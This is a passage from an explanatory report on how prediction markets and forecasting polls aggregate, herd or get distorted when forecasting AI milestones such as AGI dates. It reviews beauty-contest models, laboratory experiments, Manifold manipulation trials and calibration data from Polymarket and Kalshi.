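AI questions differ in how many of these uncertainties they have. Traders can see whether anything has changed on the public leaderboard that decides which company has the best model at the end of the month, but nobody outside a laboratory knows whether it has just had a breakthrough. Traders on Polymarket also can't easily tell whether an account belongs to an employee, a careful researcher or a fan. After the $31 purchase in the olympiad contract, for example, other traders had no way to know whether the buyer had seen a model's results. Contracts on the date of AGI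 have another problem, because information about a risky research program often makes both very early and very late dates more likely. A single yes/no contract has only two payoffs, which rules out the kind of herding in the table as long as traders' tips bear only on whether the answer is yes. Traders who are unsure whether there is any news can still herd. Manifold's play-money market on the year of a demanding Turing test has many possible outcomes, so both kinds of herding could occur there.

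### The beauty contest

Traders who know what other people know may still ignore their own evidence if they plan to sell before the contract settles. In 1936, John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers chose the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize went to the reader whose choices came closest to the average choice. A sensible competitor would ignore their own taste and guess what others would choose. Since the others were doing the same, everybody ended up "anticipating what average opinion expects the average opinion to be". Economists call a market in which traders bet on one another's opinions, rather than on the event, a beauty contest.

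Morris and Shin (2002) modeled this in *Social Value of Public Information*. Each person chooses a number, loses points for being far from the truth, and competes to be closer than others are to everybody else's numbers. The weight on this competition, r, runs from 0, when only the truth matters, to nearly 1. Everyone sees the same public signal, and each person also has a private one. The precision of a signal is 1 divided by its variance, written α for the public signal and β for the private one.

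With r at zero, the best choice gives the private signal a weight of β / (α + β). With a positive r, the only equilibrium gives it

β(1 − r) / [α + β(1 − r)],

and the public signal gets the rest. If both signals are equally precise, so that α = β = 1, and r is 0.5, the weight on private information falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

The reason is that a public signal is a better guide to other people's opinions than a private one. Suppose that public evidence points to AGI in 2030 and Dana's own research points to 2036, so Dana's best estimate is 2033. To guess the average estimate, Dana reasons that others have also seen the public evidence and that their private research centers on the true date, which Dana puts at 2033. The average estimate should therefore be halfway between 2030 and 2033, or 2031.5. The weight on Dana's own research is 1/4 in this guess, down from 1/2 in Dana's estimate of the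 date, and it halves again with each further step of guessing what others think about others' estimates. Averaging over all these steps with r at 0.5 gives a weight of 1/3, so Dana chooses 2032.

If everybody does this and the true date is 2036, their private errors cancel out but the error in the public evidence doesn't. Their average answer is 2032. It would have been 2033 if they had cared only about the truth.

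Morris and Shin controversially concluded that releasing more accurate public information can leave people further from the truth. This happens only when the precision of public information, α, is less than (2r − 1)(1 − r) times the precision of private information, β, where r is the weight people put on matching others. Because that factor is never greater than 1/8, private information must be more than eight times as precise as public information. Outsiders rarely have private evidence that good about AI milestones, so the case for publishing less is weak. People still overweight public information whenever r is above zero.

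A trader who is certain to hold a contract until it settles has no reason to care what others think of it, so r is zero for that trader. The value of r depends on how many people plan to sell early. *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets* (Allen, Morris and Shin, 2006) studies an asset that pays out on a fixed date but is held until then by a series of traders, each of whom buys it and sells it one period later. Today's price then depends on the average guess about tomorrow's price, which depends on tomorrow's average guess about the price after that, and so on until the asset pays.

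In a hypothetical market, a contract on an AI milestone settles in 2033 and traders can resell it at any time. Public evidence justifies a price of 40 cents, private evidence on average justifies 60, and the two are equally precise. If buyers hold the contract to settlement, the price should average about 50 cents. If they expect to resell it once to similar people, private evidence gets a weight of 1/4 instead of 1/2, and the price is 45 cents. With two resales it is 42.5 cents. If the contract changes hands every month until 2033, private evidence has almost no effect and today's price stays at 40 cents. These figures are rough because the model assumes an asset whose value can be any number, whereas the contract pays either nothing or $1.

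In the extreme case, traders learn nothing from past prices. Allen and colleagues show that when traders do learn from them, the price stays closer to the average opinion of the asset's value, and closer still if traders tolerate more risk or have better information. The price moves toward the true value in small steps and catches up with average opinion only in the last round of trading. The gap between price and average opinion should be much smaller for a contract that settles at the end of the month than for one that settles in 2033.

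Patient traders could remove much of this bias by buying at 40 cents and waiting. In a two-round version of the model with very noisy trading, the bias disappears when the same traders stay until the end. Few people may be willing to hold a 2033 contract until the end, because their money could earn interest elsewhere, which is the long-horizon problem Maresca described. Some traders will also need their money back before then, and Allen and colleagues point out that this is enough to bring back part of the bias.

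A short holding period also changes what is worth researching. A trader who finds a subtle reason why AGI is harder than people think will profit next month only if other traders have noticed it by then. Guessing which laboratory will make the next big announcement could pay much sooner. The price of a 2033 contract may therefore contain much more information about next month's headlines than about 2033.

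### Copying without money

Forecasting polls have no resale price, but people who make public predictions have reputations. In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues mentioned a model by Scharfstein and Stein in which a manager copies an earlier manager to look more able. Suppose half of all forecasters are experts who always get a yes/no question right and the other half guess at random. An observer who sees two forecasters agree should raise the chance that each is an expert from 50% to 60%. If they disagree, it falls to 33%. The forecasters' reputations therefore rise or fall before anyone knows the answer.

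Once a question resolves, a forecaster who was alone in being right can recover their reputation. A question about AGI could take decades to resolve, and a forecaster who wants to be invited onto panels in the meantime has a strong reason to choose a date close to everyone else's. Observers who suspect copying will be less impressed by agreement, but they can't easily tell who copied. Park and Sabourian cite a model by Dasgupta and Prat in which professional traders' concern for reputation eventually outweighs the profit from using their own information, and a cascade begins. The model applies more to fund managers than to anonymous Polymarket accounts.

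Some forecasters gain by differing from others, and Morris and Shin show that such people give too much weight to their private information. A forecasting tournament that rewards only the top few places may have this effect, since a contestant who submits the community forecast will rarely win.

Anchoring, which means starting from a number one has seen and adjusting too little, can lead forecasters to follow one another even when they have no incentive to. On Metaculus, the displayed community forecast is an obvious anchor. Suppose it shows 2030 and fifty new forecasters have private views that range from 2030 to 2042. If each enters a date halfway between 2030 and their own view, the entries range from 2030 to 2036. The range has halved although nobody has learned anything, and the next visitor sees a crowd that looks more certain than it is. Nechepurenko (2026) argues in *Price as Focal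 Point* that market prices have a similar effect on journalists, donors and officials. A published probability shows them what other people seem to believe, and they can organize their behavior around it whether or not it is accurate.

A forecaster who knows little should stay close to the displayed forecast, and one who knows something should combine it with their own evidence. The combined forecast becomes too extreme if the same evidence is counted twice, as when a forecaster raises their estimate after reading about a record test score, then raises it again because the community forecast rose on the same report.

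Forecasters who never look at one another's numbers can still make the same mistakes because they read the same sources. Morris and Shin consider private signals that each contain a shared error and an individual one. Averaging removes the individual errors but not the shared one. If the two errors are equally large, the average of 100 forecasters is about as accurate as the average of two forecasters with no error in common. Many people who forecast AI progress follow the same laboratories' announcements, the same benchmarks and a few well-known commentators, so 1,800 forecasters on a Metaculus question probably provide far fewer independent opinions.

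### Telling copying from shared evidence

Forecasters often agree for good reason. Everybody who reads the same leaderboard should reach a similar view of which model is ahead, and a price that jumps within minutes of a new result may be reflecting that result correctly. Forecasters are herding when they respond to one another rather than to the evidence, and several patterns in data could help to tell the two apart.

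The most direct test of copying compares people who can see the crowd's forecast with people who can't. If both groups move their forecasts by the same amount after a model launch, they are responding to the launch. If only the group that sees the crowd's forecast moves, or it moves much further, some of its members are copying. This comparison would miss errors from shared sources, which affect both groups equally. Those errors show up only after many questions have resolved, when forecasts are wrong in the same direction more often than chance would explain.

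Price reversals can also be a sign of herding. A price that jumps on news should on average stay where it lands, while one that jumps because people copied a large buyer should tend to fall back when no news follows. Nechepurenko tests for reversals with a variance ratio, which divides the variance of half-hour price changes by six times the variance of five-minute changes. The ratio is 1 if successive changes are unrelated, higher if moves tend to continue, and lower if they tend to reverse. Polymarket's real-money contract on Donald Trump winning the 2024 election rose by about 11 cents after the June debate with Joe Biden, but only 2 cents of that remained four hours later, and the ratio was below 1. The contract rose by almost the same amount after the assassination attempt in July, but it still held all of the gain four hours later, and the ratio was above 1.

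A lasting move is weaker evidence of information than this comparison might suggest. Herding sustains itself in Park and Sabourian's model, and the price drifts in one direction for a long time in Allen and colleagues' model. Either effect would push the ratio above 1. Four hours is also very short for a contract that settles years later.

Trading records can help distinguish herding from pooled information because they show who bought when. If the price already reflects what earlier buyers knew, people who buy late in a run should break even on average before fees. If late buyers lose money in run after run, they have been buying at prices inflated by other people's enthusiasm. Forecasts should also become more accurate as more traders join if each brings independent evidence, but in a cascade accuracy stays about the same however many join.

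The last two tests need contracts that have paid out, and the AGI contracts have not. For those, analysts can look for copying only in how the forecasts move. They can compare people who see the crowd's number with people who don't, count reversals, and check whether a forecast swings back and forth more than it would if it followed the evidence.

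## Experiments on pooling, copying and manipulation

In a real market, an observer can rarely find out what each trader knew. In a laboratory, the experimenter gives traders their information, calculates the price that would reflect all of it, and compares that with the market price. The laboratory markets below paid participants, mostly students, real money according to how well they traded. The largest field experiment took place on Manifold and used play money that users could convert into donations to charity.

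### When laboratory markets pool information

In 1982 Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder ran markets in which only some traders had inside information about what an asset would pay. According to Maresca, prices conveyed the insiders' information to the other traders. Pooling is harder, because nobody knows the whole answer. Plott and Sunder (1988) tested it in *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets* by giving traders different parts of the answer. An asset's payoff depended on which of three states, X, Y or Z, occurred. If it was X, half the traders learned that it was not Y and the other half learned that it was not Z. In a working paper with the same title, Plott and Sunder (1983) describe eleven such markets, with eight or twelve traders in each.

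In one market, a certificate paid 50, 240 or 490 francs (the laboratory's currency) with equal odds. Suppose it will pay 50. Half the traders know that it won't pay 240, and on that information alone they value it at 270, the average of 50 and 490. The rest know that it won't pay 490 and value it at 145. If traders infer nothing from each other's bids, the price should rise to about 270. But anyone who knew that the certificate wouldn't pay 50 would value it at 365 and bid more than 270. A trader who sees no bids above 270 can conclude that nobody has that clue, and therefore that the certificate will pay 50.

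Traders pooled their information successfully when everyone received the same payoff, and also when payoffs differed but each state had its own contract, which paid only if that state came up. They failed when a single certificate paid different amounts to different people. A high bid might then come from someone with good news or from someone who earned more from the certificate anyway, and the other traders couldn't tell which.

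Those successes came from five markets. Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2019), in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, reran each one four times with 144 students at Chapman University in California. They kept the original payoffs in francs and the original sequence of states, and gave traders seven minutes per period. Prices mostly failed to pool the information. For example, one contract was worth 230 francs in state X to the traders who could earn most from it. The last time X came up, the contract's average price was 215 in the original experiment and 98 in the replication. If traders had relied only on their own clues, they should have bid it up to 146. Across all sessions, prices were further from the pooled value than from the value justified by traders' own clues. Groups that had already played in a similar market did not pool the information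 either.

A 2020 version of the study by Corgnet and colleagues added a design that Plott and Sunder had not tried. Each state had its own contract, which paid the same amount to any trader who held it, as in most real prediction markets. This time prices did reflect the pooled information.

| What people traded | Payoffs | Original experiment | Corgnet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One certificate | Differ between traders | Did not pool | Not repeated |
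| One contract per state | Differ between traders | Pooled | Did not pool |
| One certificate | Same for everyone | Pooled | Did not pool |
| One contract per state | Same for everyone | Not run | Pooled |

This is encouraging for markets such as Polymarket's monthly races for the best AI model, which have one contract per company and pay every winner $1 a share. But traders in those markets also have different motives. Other traders can't tell whether someone is buying Google because they like Google or because they have tested an unreleased model, which is close to the problem that prevented pooling when there was a single certificate with unequal payoffs. Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2022) call pooling "fragile" in the published version, *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, and expect it only in limited circumstances.

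In Plott and Sunder's design, traders' combined information always gives the complete answer. Corgnet and colleagues cite an experiment by Page and Siemroth in which the combined clues still left some doubt, and the market failed to pool them even with a contract for each state. They also cite several experiments in which traders had to pay for information and prices were wrong. Both limits apply to questions about AGI, where traders have to pay for information and the combined knowledge of everyone in the field wouldn't settle the date.

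Information about AI is also spread over separate platforms, since a trader on Kalshi may never look at Polymarket. Choo, Kaplan and Zhou (2025), in *Intermediaries and Information Aggregation in Fragmented Markets*, tested whether markets still pool information when traders are separated in this way. They divided 216 students into groups, each with a left market and a right market. Four people could trade only in the left market and knew one of the two states that had not come up. Four others could trade only in the right market and knew the other of those two states. Each group also had either two or six intermediaries, who had no information but could trade in both markets.

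Each group played five practice rounds and then, in all but one session, twelve real rounds of three minutes each. Once traders had some experience, prices in both markets moved toward the right answer about as fast with two intermediaries as with six. Two intermediaries earned more than the informed traders, but with six, competition removed that advantage. People who trade on both Kalshi and Polymarket can therefore carry information between the two, as well as make their prices similar. The experiment doesn't show how well this works when intermediaries have to pay fees or when the two platforms settle the same question by different rules.

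### Copying with and without a price

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, turned the theory of cascades into a game with two urns. The urns held the same two kinds of ball in opposite proportions, two-thirds to one-third. The experimenters picked an urn in secret. Participants took turns to draw a ball from it, look at it privately and announce which urn they thought it came from. They earned money for correct guesses. Later players heard the previous guesses but did not see the balls others had drawn.

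If the first two players each go by their own ball and both say urn A, the third should say A even after drawing a ball that points to urn B, much as Carol went against her unfavorable tip. Everyone after that should say A too. The first two balls both point to the wrong urn one time in nine and to the right urn four times in nine, so about one in five cascades that start this way is wrong.

Players mostly behaved as the theory predicts. Anderson and Holt found that cascades formed in roughly seven in ten of the periods when earlier guesses made it rational to ignore one's own ball. Other laboratories have since reproduced the result. The game had no price, so it is a better model of pundits who publicly predict whether AGI will arrive by 2030 than of traders on Kalshi.

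In their 2005 paper *Herd Behavior in a Laboratory Financial Market*, Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino tested whether people herd when the price moves after every trade. They gave participants private clues about an asset that was worth either 0 or 100. The participants traded one at a time with a market maker, who raised the price after each purchase and lowered it after each sale. Avery and Zemsky's theory implies that nobody should herd in this setting, and herding was rare. But some participants ignored their clues in other ways. They declined to trade, or they traded against the market, selling when the price was high even though their own clue was favorable.

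Mathias Drehmann, Jörg Oechssler and Andreas Roider found much the same in *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets*, an internet experiment with more than 6,400 people. A moving price prevented herding, but contrarian trading distorted the price. The participants included 267 consultants from an international firm, so they were not all students.

In the cascade example, the commentators Ann, Bob and Carol each have a tip that is right 70% of the time. Suppose Ann and Bob have bought, and the contract on a model release stands at 84 cents. Carol's tip is also favorable, so she should put the chance at 93% and buy. If she sells because 84 cents looks expensive, the market maker concludes that her tip was unfavorable and lowers the price to 70 cents. The price then reflects the opposite of her evidence and is closer to 50 cents than it should be. A price that looks cautious may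 therefore be as uninformative as one driven up by copied purchases, though the errors are in opposite directions.

These experiments suggest that a pure cascade is unlikely in an active market on a simple yes/no AI contract. They provide less evidence about contracts on which traders are unsure whether anyone has news, because everyone in the basic games knew that the others had clues and how reliable the clues were. That uncertainty brought herding back in Avery and Zemsky's theory.

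### Seeing the crowd's estimate

On a forecasting poll such as Metaculus, people see a number rather than a sequence of trades. Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, studied this situation with 144 students in Zurich. The students gave five successive estimates for each of six factual questions, on subjects such as Swiss population density and crime. Between estimates, some saw the average of their group's answers, some saw everyone's answers, and some saw nothing. All of the students earned money for accuracy.

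When students saw other people's answers, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's combined estimate did not become more accurate.

Simon Farrell replied in the same journal that the data also showed a benefit, since the typical individual's estimate did improve. Both findings can be true, because the average squared error of individuals equals the squared error of the group's mean plus the variance of the individual estimates. Suppose that AGI will arrive in 2036 and three forecasters say 2030, 2034 and 2038. If each moves halfway to the mean, they say 2032, 2034 and 2036. The mean is still 2034, but the individuals' average squared error is lower.

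| | Forecasts | Mean | Squared error of the mean | Variance | Average squared error of individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2030, 2034, 2038 | 2034 | 4 | 10.7 | 14.7 |
| After | 2032, 2034, 2036 | 2034 | 4 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

Seeing one another's numbers helps the forecasters, but it doesn't make their mean more useful to a newspaper that quotes it. A newspaper that quotes the range will report four years of uncertainty when it should report eight.

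Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) challenged the conclusion about the group itself in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*. They arranged 1,360 people in networks in which each person saw only a few others' estimates. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's average became more accurate after people saw their contacts' estimates. People whose first estimates were poor revised them more, which moved the average toward the estimates of the better-informed. When one person sat at the center and everybody else saw that person's estimate, the group moved toward it, whether that made the group more or less accurate.

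Whether a visible forecast helps therefore depends on who declines to revise their own. In estimation tasks with a factual answer, people who know more seem to revise less. This pattern is less clear for AGI dates, where a forecaster might not revise because of a settled view about technology rather than better evidence. A few widely read commentators may also be in the position of the person at the center of the network.

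### Moving a price on purpose

A trader can raise a contract's price by buying it. A laboratory might do this to look close to a breakthrough, or a campaigner to make AGI look imminent. The usual reply is that other traders can profit when the price is pushed away from the truth, so they will push it back.

In *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006), Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter offered some traders in a laboratory market a bonus for high prices. Those traders made higher offers, but the others allowed for this by changing the prices at which they would trade, and the final prices were no less accurate than in markets without a bonus. However, Corgnet and colleagues list this experiment among single-asset markets with substantial mispricing, so prices may already have been too inaccurate for manipulation to do much harm. By contrast, Deck,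 Lin and Porter found in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (2013) that manipulators who had plenty of money and cared only about misleading observers could ruin the price as a forecast.

Early evidence from outside the laboratory was also reassuring. Colin Camerer placed large random bets on horses at a racetrack and cancelled them about twelve minutes later, and the effect on the odds vanished within around 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), who describe the experiment in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, argue that a racetrack is a poor guide, because races are frequent and bettors probably agree on roughly what the odds should be.

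Their own experiment is the largest to date. Between December 2023 and April 2024 they picked 817 yes/no markets on Manifold, each with at least ten traders, and randomly assigned them to three groups. In one group they bought Yes shares until the price rose five percentage points, in another they bought No shares until it fell five, and in the third they did nothing. They made one trade in each treated market, without basing it on any information. No trade cost more than 200 mana, or $2 at the rate Manifold then charged.

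The purchases opened a gap of ten points between the average Yes market and the average No market. The gap would have closed if other traders had fully corrected the prices, but it was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. The 60-day estimate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 8 points. It includes 46 markets that had already resolved, where the purchase could no longer affect the price. Without them, the gap was 5.9 points.

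Some markets recovered faster than others. The table shows how much of the ten-point gap remained after a week. For the last four rows, Rasooly and Rozzi split the sample at the median. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the feature had no effect.

| Feature of the market | Gap with more of the feature | Gap with less of it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question also on Metaculus (yes or no) | 5.3 | 7.7 | 0.10 |
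| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 | 8.1 | 0.04 |
| Number of traders | 6.7 | 8.3 | 0.06 |
| Number of comments | 6.9 | 8.4 | 0.07 |
| Total trading volume | 6.9 | 8.1 | 0.19 |

All the differences are in the direction that theory predicts, but only the one for recent trading is significant at the 5% level. Markets with more traders also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that adding traders would protect a price. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, 6.3 of the ten points remained after a week.

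Herding could explain why traders left so much of the shock in place, since a trader who sees the price rise from 40% to 45% may assume that the buyer knew something. But Rasooly and Rozzi's model shows that herding isn't necessary. In a simulated market of 11 traders who never learn from the price, only 40% of a shock disappears in the long run, because cautious traders with limited money won't bet enough to remove the rest. With 31 traders, 67% disappears. If the 11 traders instead give the market price a weight of 80% in their own beliefs, only 16% of the shock disappears, and if they defer to the price completely, all of it remains.

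The Manifold markets had 27 traders on average and had recovered 44% of the shock after 60 days. The model predicts a larger recovery for a crowd of that size that ignores the price, so some traders may have copied the price. This evidence is weak, because the model's traders all have the same wealth and keep checking the market, while many Manifold users bet once and never return. Questions that are also on Metaculus recovered faster. This too suggests copying, because those traders had another estimate to consult. If so, Manifold's agreement with Metaculus on an AI question comes partly from traders reading Metaculus, and the two forecasts are not independent.

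Play money might explain this result, so Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test in 110 Manifold markets that used Sweepcash, a currency users could exchange for dollars at about one to one. From December 2024 to February 2025, they moved prices in these markets by four points, with trades that cost $15.72 on average. The gap between markets pushed toward Yes and those pushed toward No shrank from eight points to 4.6 after six days, a drop of about 42%. Recovery looks quicker than in the main experiment, but the sample is small. Among markets with trading in the previous day, 43% of the gap disappeared in the Sweepcash markets, compared with 51% in the play-money ones. Real stakes did not make prices much harder to move, at least at this scale.

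Nobody has run the same experiment on a market with millions of dollars in it. Rasooly and Rozzi's model predicts that a price shift of a given size would last longer there because it would cost more to undo. But such a shift would also cost far more to create. The cost of moving the price varies enormously among AI contracts on real-money exchanges. Almost anyone could have afforded to move Polymarket's olympiad contract, for example. Trading volume is an imperfect guide to this cost because it can include wash trading, in which people trade with themselves.

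*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulates a rich trader, often called a whale, who has a mistaken view. How far the whale moved the price depended on its share of the market's money and on how wrong it was. The other bettors eventually corrected the price, but more slowly if they were stubborn or moved their own estimates toward the market's. This correction depends on each bettor receiving a fresh and usually good signal of the true state of the race in every period, an assumption that suits elections better than AGI.

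### What carries over to AI milestones

Traders in the laboratory learned within minutes whether they had been right, and then traded again. The Shanghai groups in the study of separate markets needed several rounds before prices converged, and Maresca's review cites earlier work by Forsythe and Lundholm in which pooling was more likely when traders had repeated experience. Monthly contracts on the best AI model offer that kind of practice, but a bet on AGI before 2030 has only one round, which may last years. Until it ends, traders can learn from the price but not from the outcome.

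Traders also have less reason to correct a bad price when a market takes a long time to resolve. Rasooly and Rozzi's sample excluded markets that would not resolve by the end of 2025, so a trader who noticed one of their five-point shocks could hope to profit within weeks or months. They left out longer-running markets, such as those resolving in 2030, because other platforms have few like them, but noted that such markets may be relatively easy to manipulate. AI was the most common topic in the sample, with 103 markets, so the experiment is good evidence about play-money markets on AI questions that resolve soon. It probably understates how vulnerable markets on AGI dates are to manipulation.

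The laboratory results on accuracy are the hardest to transfer to markets on AI milestones, because they depend on comparing the price with a known answer. Results about how people respond to one another are easier to transfer because they don't require one. An experimenter could place small random trades on a set of AGI contracts now and measure how long the effects last. On a real-money exchange, this might break rules against manipulation. Manifold or a forecasting poll could run an equivalent experiment by showing some users a randomly shifted community forecast and the rest the true one, provided that it told them afterwards.

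## What the trading records of large prediction markets show

Researchers who study real markets have no known answer to compare a price with, so they wait for contracts to resolve and then check prices against outcomes across many thousands of them. Polymarket settles every trade on a public blockchain and Kalshi publishes its trades, so both real-money markets now have long records. None of the studies below reports results for AI contracts separately. The closest category is technology, which accounts for about 1% of the money on Polymarket.

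### How often contracts pay at each price

Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, collected 1.2 billion trades on all subjects between November 2022 and April 2026. For contracts that had resolved, they compared the price buyers paid with how often the shares paid $1:

| Average price paid | Shares that paid $1 |
|---|---|
| 5.2¢ | 5.0% |
| 25.3¢ | 25.0% |
| 45.1¢ | 45.4% |
| 65.3¢ | 65.8% |
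| 85.2¢ | 86.2% |
| 95.2¢ | 95.8% |

Prices were off by one percentage point at most. But each trade counts once, so the markets with the most trades dominate the averages. Prices would also pass this test if traders all copied one good public forecast, so it can't distinguish information aggregation from herding.

In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts, again on all subjects. Prices were informative and became more accurate as contracts approached closing. But cheap contracts won far less often than their buyers needed to break even after fees. Economists call this tendency to overpay for unlikely outcomes and underpay for likely ones the favorite–longshot bias.

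The size of the favorite–longshot bias on Polymarket depends on how returns are averaged. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, examined purchases below 10 cents on all subjects. These purchases lost 19.3% per dollar, though the margin of error was wide enough to include zero. They lost 6.3% when every contract counted equally. When related contracts counted together as one event, they gained 4.1%, because events with many contracts had lower returns and no longer dominated the average. Sports contracts did not show the bias.

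The study's technology category presumably includes AI contracts along with others. In its 3,656 resolved markets, purchases below 10 cents lost 20.7% on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.6% to 35.7%. For a 5-cent contract, that loss implies a true chance of about 4%, so the price is off by only about one percentage point. This error matters more to people buying the contract than to people using its price as a forecast. Weighting purchases by money gives a similar loss, but the interval again includes zero.

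The favorite–longshot bias can arise without copying, since people may misjudge small probabilities or enjoy a bet with a large prize. The bias also doesn't come from a fixed group of naive gamblers. The 10% of accounts with the strongest habit of buying longshots made 26.6% of the next month's longshot purchases, but lost money at about the same rate as everyone else.

Kalshi traders also favor Yes. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) analyzed 41.6 million trades on all subjects. On contracts about what a particular person or company will do, traders bought Yes about 61% of the time and Yes won about 32% of the time, as Edelstein (2026) reports in *Better To Bet On ‘No’ In Order To Win Money At Kalshi*. Those percentages alone don't prove that Yes was overpriced, since a cheap Yes share can be a good purchase even if it usually loses. The stronger evidence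 is that market makers profited from the excess demand for Yes. Kalshi's contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI concerns a single company, so it may attract the same kind of buyer.

### Topic, horizon and trade size

The same price can imply different probabilities in different kinds of market. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025 to measure how calibration varies. For each group of trades, Le estimated a slope for correcting prices. The corrected odds are the odds implied by the price raised to the power of the slope, ignoring a further adjustment that is often small. Prices need no correction if the slope is 1, are too close to 50% if it is above 1, and are too extreme if it is below 1.

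| Subject (Kalshi) | Last hour | 1–2 days before closing | 2–7 days | More than a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

A political contract at 70 cents a few days before closing has odds of 7 to 3. Raising those odds to the power of 1.83 gives a probability of about 83%. A weather contract at 70 cents in its last hour should be read as a probability of about 64%.

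Herding would be expected to produce the weather pattern, because traders who count the same evidence twice push a price too far. But Le suggests that weather traders overreact to meteorologists' forecasts, which doesn't require them to copy one another. The political pattern is the opposite of what herding should produce, since prices stayed too close to 50% and traders who copy one another should push them away from it. Le tentatively attributes this to committed people on both sides who keep trading against each other. Political prices on Polymarket also stayed too close to 50%.

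In Kalshi's political markets, larger purchases were at prices that needed more correction. The slope was 1.19 for purchases of a single contract and 1.74 for purchases of more than 100. This casts some doubt on the idea that a wealth-weighted price is better because accurate traders become rich. But Le did not find the effect in Kalshi's sports markets, and on Polymarket it was too uncertain to rely on.

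Le has no category for AI or technology. On Polymarket, technology launches fall under "Other", which also includes celebrity events and jokes and contains 42.5% of the markets. This makes AI prices harder to interpret. In April 2026, Kalshi traders gave OpenAI a 15% chance of announcing AGI before 2027. A 15-cent price would imply a probability of about 5% if the contract behaved like Kalshi's distant political contracts, or about 16% if it behaved like the entertainment ones. Nobody has the data to tell which comparison is right. Le also estimates that about half of the variation in slopes between groups is estimation noise, so even the table's figures are rough.

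### Why distant deadlines pull prices toward 50%

More than a month before closing, prices in five of Le's six categories were too close to 50%. One cause is the long-horizon problem.

In Maresca's example, a trader values a 50-cent contract at 60 cents. The same 50 cents invested at 4% a year would grow to about 61 cents in five years without the risk, so the trader doesn't buy the contract, and its price stays ten cents below the trader's estimate.

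This would make distant prices less accurate in both directions. In Werner Antweiler's 2012 model, which Maresca summarizes, the errors lean toward 50% because a No share in an unlikely event costs more than a Yes share, so traders must tie up more money to correct an overpriced contract than one underpriced by the same amount. If a contract worth 20 cents trades at 18, a Yes buyer pays 18 cents and expects to earn 2 cents, a return of 11%. If it trades at 22, a No buyer pays 78 cents and expects to earn the same 2 cents, a return of less than 3%.

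If everybody agrees that a milestone has a 20% chance of arriving within five years and can earn 4% a year elsewhere, buying Yes makes sense only below 16.4 cents, which would grow to 20 cents in that time. Buying No makes sense only below 65.8 cents, which corresponds to a Yes price above 34.2. Between 16 and 34 cents, nobody has a reason to trade. This range extends much further above 20 cents than below it, so a price that drifts within it will usually be too high. For an event with an 80% chance, the range is 66 to 84 cents and the price will usually be too low.

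The same calculation shows how far prices on the AGI ladder can be from traders' beliefs. In April 2026 the contract on an OpenAI announcement before 2030 cost 44 cents and had about 3.7 years to run. Without interest on positions, that price could persist even if every trader thought the chance was as low as 35% or as high as 51%. Kalshi and Polymarket now pay interest on positions, which narrows the range.

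The best evidence that real prices behave like this comes from Intrade, a now-closed real-money exchange. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen (2013) analyzed more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 of its markets, none of them about AI. Prices were reasonably well calibrated shortly before a market expired, but for events further in the future, they were too low for likely outcomes and too high for unlikely ones. Maresca puts the error in their data at between 4.7 and 10.9 percentage points.

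Some of that gap may have other causes, because distant events differ from near ones in more than the waiting time. Maresca ran simulated markets with language models as traders and gave them the same information whether the contract settled in four days or two years. The longer wait added only 0.72 points of error, while Antweiler's model predicted about six. Simulated traders may be more rational than people, so the true effect could well be larger.

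Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found another reason to doubt that a shortage of cash is the main cause of the bias. On some Polymarket events, traders can use the same dollar as security for bets on several competing outcomes, so they need less cash to sell overpriced longshots. If the shortage were the main cause, bets on longshots should lose less on these events, but they lost 7.8%, compared with 5.9% elsewhere. The two groups contain different events, so the comparison is only suggestive.

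The long-horizon problem is caused by people who don't trade, rather than by herding. The direction of its bias is known, so a reader can partly correct for it, but nobody can yet say how large it is for AI contracts that settle in several years. Le's Kalshi data begin in 2021 and put everything more than a month from closing into one group.

### Whether an event will happen, and when

A contract with a deadline combines two questions, whether an event will happen and when, because it pays only if the event happens by the deadline. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, separated the two by treating each deadline ladder on Polymarket, a set of contracts on the same event with different deadlines, as a single forecast. Their ladders concern wars, strikes, ceasefires and diplomacy, not AI.

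The United States struck Iran on 28 February 2026. A week earlier, a contract on a strike by that date cost 20 cents, while the contracts for 31 March and 31 December cost 63 and 75 cents. The December price implied a 75% chance of a strike that year. Dividing 20 by 75 gives a 27% chance that a strike, if one came that year, would come by 28 February.

The log score splits in the same way. On these three contracts alone, traders had given a 20% probability to what happened, for a score of log₂ 0.20 = −2.32. Apart from rounding, that is the sum of log₂ 0.75 = −0.42 for whether there would be a strike and log₂ 0.27 = −1.91 for its timing. Traders had been fairly sure that there would be a strike, and most of the penalty came from expecting it later.

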